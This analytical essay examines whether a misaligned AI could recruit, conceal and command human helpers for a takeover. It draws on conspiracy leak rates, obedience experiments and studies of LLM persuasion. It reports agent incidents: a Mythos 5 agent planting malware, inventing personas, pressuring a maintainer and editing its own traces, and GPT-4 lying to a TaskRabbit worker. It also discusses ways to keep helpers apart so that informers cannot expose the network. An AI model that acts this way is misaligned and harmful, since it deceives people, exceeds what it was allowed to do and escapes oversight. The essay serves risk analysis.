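Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group with about 10,000 members in Japan. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. If one leak exposed everything, as Grimes assumes, the police would have stopped the group five years earlier.

In November 1989 members of Aum murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was working against the group, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers dropped an Aum badge in the family's flat. A few months later another killer fell out with the group and anonymously sent the authorities an accurate map showing where the child's body was. The police searched the area but found nothing, and the leak did not stop the group.

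More warnings followed. In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, but the police focused on a local man whose wife was among the victims. Neighbours of an Aum compound complained of fumes that July, and soil tests later found traces of chemicals left by sarin. A national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. The police were wary of appearing to persecute a religion, and forces in different regions each held part of the evidence. They finally planned large raids for 22 March, but Aum heard about them and attacked the subway two days earlier.

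Aum's history shows why it matters whether anyone acts on a report. If each helper has a 1% chance of talking in a year but the authorities act on only one report in ten, the effective *p* is 0.1%, and the one-year limit in the table rises from 5 people to 51. A report that a chatbot was recruiting criminals might be especially easy to dismiss as a joke or a delusion. Acting late is also dangerous, because an AI that learned of an investigation might carry out its plan early, as Aum did.

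### An AI at the centre

An AI's unwitting helpers could talk freely without revealing much. An electrician who wired a rented building, for example, could reveal only that the client was odd. Grimes says that N should include only people who know enough about the deception, so for a network of several thousand helpers, N might be only a handful. But helpers who didn't know the work was secret would have no reason to hide it. They would answer an investigator's questions, and someone who compared enough of their answers might work out what the work was for.

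Human conspirators usually learn one another's names because they recruit friends and meet to make plans. An AI could hold separate conversations with all its helpers at once, so a helper who went to the police could not name the others the way Goerdeler did. People also leak secrets by boasting when drunk, which an AI would not do, although another AI system or a second copy of the same one might report the AI.

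Invented numbers can illustrate how much this separation could help. If 100 human plotters all know one another and each has a 1% yearly chance of talking, the risk that someone exposes the whole group is 63% a year. If the 100 people instead deal only with an AI, are just as likely to talk, and one report in ten lets investigators trace the AI, the risk of full exposure from its helpers falls to 9.5% a year. Adding a 5% yearly chance that the AI's developers find the plan in the system's own records raises the total to 14% a year, or 53% over five years. Separation makes the network much safer in any one year, but a five-year plan would still be more likely than not to fail.

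The developers' chance of finding the plan matters so much because everything passes through the AI. Its conversations may leave copies on computers that belong to the developer, a cloud provider or the helper, and payments leave records at banks. An investigator who gained access to the central system might find every helper at once, including those who had told no one. Such records can also expose people long after the event. Soviet messages that American codebreakers intercepted in the 1940s were released in the 1990s and confirmed that Ted Hall had been a spy. If the AI were still preparing its takeover a year after a record was made, someone who read it then could ruin the plan.

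Records also make an informer easier to believe. Snowden had documents, which is why he succeeded where earlier whistleblowers had failed. A helper who had saved an AI's messages would also have evidence to show. This advantage may shrink as convincing forgeries become easier to make. Investigators would then need the company that ran the system or the bank that handled the money to confirm the records.

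Keeping helpers apart would also make it harder for them to act together. Officers are more likely to join a coup if they expect others to, but a person who knows only an anonymous contact online cannot check that anyone else is involved, and might suspect a police trap. If the AI introduced its helpers to one another to reassure them, each would have more to tell the police. Separation is therefore better suited to jobs that people can do alone, such as renting a building, than to seizing a capital.

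### Rewards for informers

According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. Governments can change both the losses and the rewards. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* argues that an amnesty can make conspirators the people most likely to expose a conspiracy. Without an amnesty, a conspirator who confesses also admits to a crime.

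Suppose a helper expects another 20,000 from the AI, thinks there is a 10% chance of getting caught, and considers prison as bad as losing 500,000. Carrying on is worth 20,000 − 50,000, or −30,000, on average. Without an amnesty, confessing means certain prison and a loss of 500,000, so the helper stays quiet despite regretting the arrangement. With an amnesty, the helper loses nothing by confessing, which makes it the better choice by 30,000. Adding a reward of 100,000 would make it better by 130,000, and the AI would have to pay far more than 20,000 to keep the helper.

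Offers of amnesty should work particularly well on strangers who helped for money, because they would not be betraying friends. If only the first person to come forward received amnesty, helpers whom the AI had kept apart could not agree to stay silent, and each would have reason to worry that another was already talking to the police. Blackmail victims might respond even better, since an amnesty could also cover the earlier offence the AI was using to blackmail them.

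Rewards would do less to expose people who did not know they had anything to report. The freight clerk who redirected a shipment of servers would have to learn that the email from head office was false before money could make a difference. Convinced helpers are even harder to reach with rewards. Someone who sincerely believes that AI systems would govern better than people might turn down both the money and the amnesty, and would be less likely to talk in the first place. Offers of money would also attract mistaken and dishonest claims, which someone would have to sort through without missing the real ones.

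## Whether people obey directions from machines

A helper who keeps an AI's secret is useful to it only if they also do what it asks. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how far people will follow orders they dislike, and in the 2010s some began using robots to give the orders. Newer experiments test whether people act on bad advice from a language model. Software already directs ride-hailing drivers and warehouse workers all day. Most of this evidence comes from tasks that were dull or looked harmless, and much less of it covers people harming others on a machine's orders.

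### Milgram's shock experiments

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with 40 men who thought they had come to Yale for a study of memory. Each man was the "teacher" and tested a "learner" in the next room, who was an accomplice of the experimenter. For each wrong answer, the teacher was told to press a switch that seemed to give the learner an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising with each error up to 450. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four prods, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

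Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that at most 3% of people would. Money does not explain the result, because the men could keep their $4.50 whatever they did.

Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his obedience experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. The table gives some of the counts that *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) took from his archive.

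| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner shouts and demands to be let out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
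| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The telephone version most resembles an AI that sends messages. Milgram later wrote that some of its participants lied to him, saying they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. An AI could be deceived in the same way by any helper it could not watch. Recorded instructions seem to have produced slightly more obedience than the telephone, but with 40 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

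Explicit orders mattered more than any other factor Haslam and colleagues examined. Milgram reported in *The Perils of Obedience* that when teachers could choose the shock level themselves, their average was below 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 stopped at or before the learner's first loud protest. They had no wish to hurt him, so few people would probably carry out a harmful act if an AI only hinted at it.

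Two other versions of the experiment bear on how an AI might organise its helpers. In one, nearly everyone carried on when they only had to read out the words and somebody else gave the shocks, which suggests that dividing a harmful task into parts makes each part easier to accept. In the other, very few carried on after seeing two others refuse, and an AI could hide such refusals from its helpers by keeping them apart.

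### Doubts about what Milgram measured

Many of Milgram's participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry, Brannigan and colleagues used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews the experimenter recorded right after the sessions. According to the British Psychological Society, most of the participants doubted that anyone had come to serious harm.

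On the other hand, Milgram's first 40 participants rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14 on average. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter. People who were sure they were watching an act are unlikely to have reacted like that. Many were probably unsure, and trusted that a university would not let them injure someone. If so, the 65% figure is too high for people who know they are doing harm, but may be about right for people who have been told that everything is under control.

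The sessions were also less orderly than Milgram described. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often went well beyond the four prods. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings against the five steps a teacher had to complete for each shock, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. None of the obedient participants followed the steps throughout. They broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for people who later quit. Often they read the next question aloud while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it.

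Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that these people were not willingly serving science and may have felt trapped. The tapes can't show what anyone was thinking, but they suggest that someone under this kind of pressure will press the switch and neglect the rest of the job. An AI could get a door unlocked this way, but it would have trouble getting a laboratory procedure done properly.

Psychologists still disagree about why people obeyed. One theory is that they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims. But *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a recent study that used Milgram's method, cites evidence that obedience was just as high when researchers presented the memory test as commercial marketing. This suggests that an ordinary business purpose might be enough. Obedience also does not seem to have been limited to the 1960s. When Jerry Burger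 repeated the experiment in 2006, with lower voltages and careful screening, he found rates "only slightly lower" than Milgram's, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*.

### Robots in charge

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, replaced the shocks with a tedious task. They asked 27 people at the University of Manitoba to rename computer files by hand, supposedly to produce data for a machine learning system, and told them three times that they could stop whenever they liked. Anyone who tried to stop heard a series of prods like Milgram's. The prods came from an actor in a lab coat for 14 people, and from Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a child's voice, for the other 13.

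Twelve of the 14 people with the human experimenter (86%) kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with six of the 13 with the robot (46%). Two of the researchers wrote in *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), an article for the World Economic Forum, that people argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some thought it might be broken but carried on anyway.

The study had only 13 participants, so a result of 46% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 71%. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden person controlled the robot from the next room, and the researchers introduced it as a machine the engineering department was testing. Participants had good reason to think that the university wanted them to obey it, and some seem to have treated a human as the real authority.

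*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the experiment to robots of different shapes and to one that people knew was remotely controlled. About half of the participants again continued after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or apparent independence, and suspected that its perceived position mattered more. If so, an AI without a body might be only slightly less likely to be obeyed, provided that someone put it in charge. But small experiments often miss real effects, so this is tentative.

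Acting with authority does not reliably make a robot more persuasive. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality (2025)* reviews experiments on robot authority and finds mixed results. In one experiment described by the University of Toronto, robots that behaved with less authority were more persuasive. The review also cites work by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and might not accept that it had the right to punish.

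People were far more trusting in a simulated fire. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead each volunteer to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 people followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had watched it get lost minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

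The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several possible explanations. The volunteers may have guessed that the fire was not real, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. Any of these would make the result a poor guide to how people behave in a real fire. Still, the robot's mistakes deterred some people from following it only when they happened during the emergency. An AI that caused or announced a crisis might benefit from the same reluctance to stop and reconsider.

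A robot can also get people to leave it running. In an experiment reported by The Next Web (2018), researchers told volunteers that they could switch off a small robot after talking to it. In about half the sessions, the robot objected and said it was afraid. Thirteen people left it on. Nobody had ordered them to switch it off, so they gave up nothing by being kind, whereas an engineer would have to disobey an employer who had ordered a shutdown.

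These robots predate conversational AI. Their designers or hidden operators chose their words, and Cormier's robot met most objections with a few stock phrases. A language model could answer a person's particular reason for stopping, which might raise obedience above 46%. But people today have years of experience with chatbots that make things up, so they might also obey less often.

### Bad advice from a language model

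Nobody insists on advice as they would on an order, but people can still follow it against their own interests or principles. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others, and each participant read one of these answers before judging. Their judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it.

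In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues tested how advice affects honesty when real money is at stake. The 1,572 participants rolled a die in private and were paid more for reporting a higher number, so they could lie without anyone knowing. People reported higher numbers after reading advice that encouraged lying, but advice that encouraged honesty made no difference. The results were the same whether a person or an early language model had written the advice, and whether or not participants knew which.

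The advice swayed people only when following it paid more. It seems to have given them an excuse to do something that already tempted them, which is weaker influence than getting them to do something they would rather not do. An AI recruiting helpers could therefore look for people who already wanted to cheat an employer or take revenge on a colleague.

Effects were larger when the AI had a hidden aim. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people and GPT-4o. Participants imagined situations such as choosing a fitness tracker on a limited budget or dealing with criticism at work. They rated four options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns and rated the options again. One option was best and the other three were harmful, such as a tracker that cost little at first but needed a subscription.

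One version of the AI tried to help. A second had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

| How often people shifted to a harmful option | Helpful AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial choices | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional choices | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

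The paper's abstract gives the first two financial figures as 35.8% and 62.3%, which makes the gap slightly smaller but still large. Giving the model a list of tactics added almost nothing to the effect of giving it a hidden aim. Most people also thought the manipulative versions were helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people who talked to the AI with only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who talked to the AI that also had the tactics.

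The participants had nothing at stake in these choices, since they were judging products without brand names for an imaginary shopper. Someone spending their own savings might check more carefully. The harm would also have fallen on the person taking the advice, whereas a misaligned AI would often need people to act against someone else. The trial is better evidence that people will fail to notice an AI's hidden aim than that they would serve an aim they knew about.

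People can find it easier to do wrong when a machine carries out the act for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used the die-rolling task again but let some people have a machine report the numbers for them. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls, compared with 12% to 16% when they only had to set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. They never had to type a lie, just as participants in Milgram's divided version never had to press the switch. A human proxy might similarly give an AI a vague instruction to deal with a rival and not ask how it would do so.

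### Software as a supervisor

Millions of people already take instructions from software at work, which researchers call algorithmic management. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied the practice at the ride-hailing company Uber through drivers' online forums and interviews. The app gave a driver about 15 seconds to accept a trip without showing the destination. Uber used passengers' ratings for much of the supervision a manager would otherwise do, and a driver whose average fell too low could lose access to the app.

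In 2019 The Verge published documents from a legal dispute about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. They described a system that tracked each worker's output and automatically generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for this reason in little more than a year. The company said that managers could override the system, but the value of that power depends on whether they use it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic.

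This shows that people will follow software's directions for years, at a scale no laboratory could reach, but not that they accept software as an authority. They want their wages, and they know that a company chose the system and that the law generally allows this. Most of the orders are also ordinary, such as to collect a passenger or pick up a box.

Workers resist in many small ways. The drivers in Rosenblat and Stark's study warned one another not to chase "surge" prices, the higher fares the app displayed to attract them to busy areas, because the surge often vanished before they arrived. In 2019 a Washington television station reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two, so that the software registered a shortage and raised the fare. The following year, Bloomberg reported that delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones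 in trees outside a Whole Foods shop. Amazon's system offered orders to whoever seemed closest, and the phones in the trees received them a fraction of a second before anyone else's.

These tricks work because the software acts on a few signals that people can learn to fake. A more capable AI would be harder to fool, but it would still depend on information from workers, phones and cameras. The drivers at the airport were also able to coordinate against the system because they could see and talk to one another, while ride-hailing usually keeps drivers apart.

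The most useful feature of such a workplace for a misaligned AI is that nobody expects an explanation. A courier does not normally know what is in a parcel or why it is going to a particular address. An AI that gained control of a delivery company's dispatch system could have thousands of unwitting helpers without persuading any of them. AI agents have already begun to hire people for small jobs. But a driver who has learned to distrust surge prices might well question an instruction to leave a parcel beside a power station.

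### Authority that nobody checked

An AI could also get people to obey by pretending to be someone they already obey. On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison, put on a Prussian captain's uniform assembled from second-hand shops. He stopped two small groups of soldiers in Berlin and ordered them to come with him to the nearby town of Köpenick, where they occupied the town hall. Voigt arrested the mayor and the treasurer, took about 4,000 marks from the town's funds and signed a receipt. He sent his prisoners to Berlin under guard, told the remaining soldiers to stay at their posts, and left.

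Voigt had no rank and no weapon that could have forced ten soldiers to obey him. They followed him because he wore a captain's uniform and soldiers in Prussia did not ask captains for identification. The mayor then faced soldiers with real bayonets. Voigt also had the post office block calls to Berlin for an hour, apparently because he understood that one question to the right office would expose him. The police caught him ten days later.

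In a series of hoaxes in the United States, people obeyed a supposed police officer without seeing a uniform. Between about 1992 and 2004, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants and other businesses and said he was a police officer investigating a theft. He told managers to detain and strip-search an employee, and stayed on the line to give further instructions. More than 70 businesses in some 30 states received such calls. In April 2004, staff at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, held an 18-year-old colleague for hours. The manager asked a man to help, and he sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions. The hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part and the manager phoned her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line.

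These people harmed someone they knew on a caller's orders, but fewer than a quarter of participants in the telephone version of Milgram's experiment obeyed to the end. The hoaxer probably had many unrecorded failures. If one manager in 20 complied, for example, he would have needed 1,400 calls to succeed 70 times. An AI could make that many calls in an afternoon, though a wave of strange calls from supposed police officers would soon make the news.

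A hospital experiment from 1966 shows that people can obey telephone orders at a much higher rate. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling had a stranger ring nurses, say he was a doctor and ask them to give a dose of an unfamiliar drug that was above the limit on its label. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it before an observer stopped them. Hospital doctors often gave orders by telephone, so the call fitted the nurses' routine. Other researchers ran a similar experiment in 1977, but they used Valium, which nurses knew well, and let the nurses consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were prepared to give the drug.

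These cases suggest that an impostor needs a role that people rarely question, a request that almost fits that role, and a victim who does not check. An AI with a copied voice would make the role more convincing, but a manager who hangs up and calls the police station's published number will still reach the real police, unless the AI also controls the telephone network.

### Harming others on a machine's orders

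Few experiments have tested whether people will hurt someone because a machine tells them to. Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński (2023) did so in *Obedience to Robot*, with a shortened version of Milgram's procedure that stopped at the tenth switch. Half of their 40 participants took orders from a humanoid robot and half from a human. In both groups 90% pressed all ten switches.

This study is the most direct evidence that people will obey a harmful order from a machine, but it is hard to reconcile with Cormier's finding that a robot had much less authority than a person. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. It also has the same old problems as Milgram's experiments. Participants could assume that a human would step in before anyone got hurt, and because they were in a university that had set up the robot, they were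 obeying the institution at least as much as the robot.

An AI may be less able than a human to take responsibility for an order. One of Milgram's participants, whom he called Fred Prozi, refused several times to continue because he thought the learner might be dying. He asked who would take responsibility, and went on to 450 volts after the experimenter said "The responsibility is mine." An AI could type the same words, but no court can imprison it, and a human helper would know that the police would arrest them instead. The AI would probably have to name a company or an official who would take responsibility, and the helper could then call them to check.

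An organisation can be unreliable even if each member is very likely to obey. Suppose a plan needs ten particular people to carry out one order each. If each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others, all ten will obey about 35% of the time. At the 46% obedience rate that Cormier and colleagues found, all ten would obey about once in 2,400 attempts. If the AI could replace anyone who refused, it would need to ask only about 22 people on average to fill the ten jobs at that rate. But about 12 of them would have refused, and each would know what the AI had asked them to do.

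Almost none of the conditions that made these participants comply would apply to a person who knowingly served a misaligned AI. No university or employer would back the request, and the harm would be real and probably criminal. The helper would also have days or months to think about it, whereas Milgram's sessions lasted about an hour. Some people might still agree for money, out of fear or from conviction, but none of these experiments measured those motives.

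Researchers could safely test part of the question by telling participants that an AI was pursuing its own goal without the experimenter's approval, then having the AI ask them to take a few dollars from another participant. A second group would get the same request from a human stranger. Comparing the two groups would show whether people are more or less willing to side with a machine than with a stranger against another person. The experiment would provide little evidence about larger crimes.

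## What AI systems have done so far to enlist people

AI systems have already hired a worker, invited strangers to a party and pressed a programmer to accept malicious code. Unlike the participants in the obedience experiments, these people had not volunteered for a study. The cases are easier to judge if we distinguish four possible results: changing someone's opinion, getting them to do one thing, keeping their loyalty, and building an organisation that keeps working for the AI. Researchers have measured changes of opinion many times, and there are a few real examples of single actions. The evidence on loyalty is patchy, and in none of the cases below did an AI come close to building an organisation.

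### The incident at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

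Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The agent mistook a public software project for part of the challenge and submitted a code change with malware hidden in it. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent looked up the people who ran the project, created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. It also messaged people directly, sometimes attaching harmful files.

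A university student who had no part in the test noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer publicly. The agent denied the charge and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It then posted as a second invented user, who claimed to have checked the code. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second user's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The student later told Reuters that the replies had made him doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that he was right (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*). The maintainer refused the change.

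The agent failed to get approval, and AISI found no harm from the attempt. But using only two made-up people who agreed with each other, it briefly unsettled someone who was right and had the technical skill to know it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The agents had more success with one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' collaborators were also other AI systems.

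AISI had created unusual conditions. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. Willison called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In a number of runs, AISI had also given the agents the wrong instructions, which made the task appear to have no solution within its limits. AISI suspects that this pushed them towards more extreme methods. The wrong instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way with the correct ones. No one had told the agents either to deceive people or to avoid doing so.

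Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions, but this rate can't be generalised to other settings because some of those agents were building on what earlier ones had left behind. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The agent was also trying to finish the task it had been set, not seeking power for itself.

### Whether the model knew its targets were real

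In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent's reasoning called them "personas", as if AISI had planted them in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether such a belief explained the attack by replaying it in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers started from the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and edited its running summary of its work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. In some trials they let the agent continue, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

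After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But when left to carry on, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After a further section explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also attacked frequently in situations where, if asked, they said this would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected an alignment test.

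Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence fits "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have had the same file. In many other attacks, the models did not consider harm to real people at all. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards the behaviour as severe.

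A model that correctly suspects it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back, which limits what these results show. They are still evidence against the most comforting account of the July incident, in which the agent would have stopped if somebody had explained that the maintainer was real. They also suggest a problem with monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning, since a monitor who read in the model's reasoning that its targets were characters in an exercise might well have let it continue.

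### Earlier and milder cases

The best-known early case comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to find out whether the model could gather resources and avoid being shut down. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

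OpenAI described this in a few lines of the document it published with the model, and many retellings made GPT-4 sound more independent than it was. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and because GPT-4 could not use a web browser, a researcher also carried out its instructions on the site. GPT-4 did come up with the excuse about poor eyesight itself, and with that lie it got an unwitting helper to perform one action.

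In June 2025 the agents in the AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, organised a gathering in a San Francisco park. The project gives several AI models a computer each and a shared chat, and lets the public watch. Its human organisers had told the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents wrote the story, arranged a date and advertised the event, and 23 people came. Members of the public gave the agents advice, and a human volunteer hosted the event. The guests knew that AI systems had invited them, which probably attracted some of them. The same project had raised about $2,000 for charity that spring.

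Since February 2026, agents have also been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a website designed for the purpose, where they can search profiles, send instructions and pay for errands such as collecting a parcel or taking a photograph. Many people signed up, but there was little work. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services for two days and earned nothing. Most of the jobs he came across were publicity for AI companies, so the agents seem to have been doing marketing on behalf of humans.

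Such a site removes the difficulty GPT-4 had in 2023. An agent that wants a package moved no longer needs a researcher to click through the pages, and it doesn't have to pretend to be human. The site also makes odd requests from an AI seem more normal, so people would be less likely to report a misaligned AI to the police. However, a company that passes on every instruction and payment can also record them.

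People chose the goal in all of these cases, including the one at AISI, but the cases differ in who decided to involve outsiders. A researcher suggested it to GPT-4, the AI Village's organisers made it part of the goal, and RentAHuman exists for that purpose. In July 2026 the Mythos 5 agent turned to deceiving people on its own initiative to finish a technical task that did not require deception.

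### How well AI changes minds in an experiment

A June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the strongest evidence on changing opinions. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to change the person's view on a British policy question. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, conversations with AI moved people's views by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8 points and professional canvassers by about 7.

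In the final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased the average donation by only about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from speed and quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Limiting the AI to a human pace and length let coached debaters match it. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. An AI that simply writes fast would lose most of its advantage on the phone or in person.

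The effects also faded. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, and talking to the AI no longer made a detectable difference to how much they donated.

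### Why so little shows outside the laboratory

If campaigns and intelligence agencies can now use an AI that persuades better than any human expert, its effects should be visible. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing toward the Republicans.

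That is weaker evidence than it looks, because other events could have hidden a small effect. If the advertisements had gained the Republicans one point while bad news lost them five, the polls would still have been wrong by four. The experiments also mostly tested conversation, whereas these were advertisements made with AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages.

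Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more relevant. A few campaigns had chatbots exchange text messages with voters, and one reported that 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those, between 10% and 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of that length. That is of little use to a party that needs millions of votes, but it might be enough for an AI looking for a few dozen helpers, although renting a warehouse for a stranger is a much bigger commitment than chatting about an election.

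Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and several used the chatbot to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report dates from 2024, when the models were less capable, and it covers only operations OpenAI had caught.

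All three of the main sceptics accept the laboratory results. But Tadepalli and Simon both think AI would struggle to hold people's attention outside a study, where nobody is paid to read long, detailed messages and anyone can close the window. Simon adds that firmly held views are harder still to shift, and Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for such studies do not hold their views very strongly. Cost figures support the point about attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000, which would be useful but would not transform an election.

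Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this, noting that the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to arrange outside a paid survey. Their results partly counter the point about settled opinions, since AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who started further from the position it was arguing for. Those people also had more room to move, however.

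Trust is harder to assess. Tadepalli says that people in studies treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, which would make experiments overstate how persuasive it is. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. Few people care much about when to exercise, so the finding may not extend to a request that could get someone fired.

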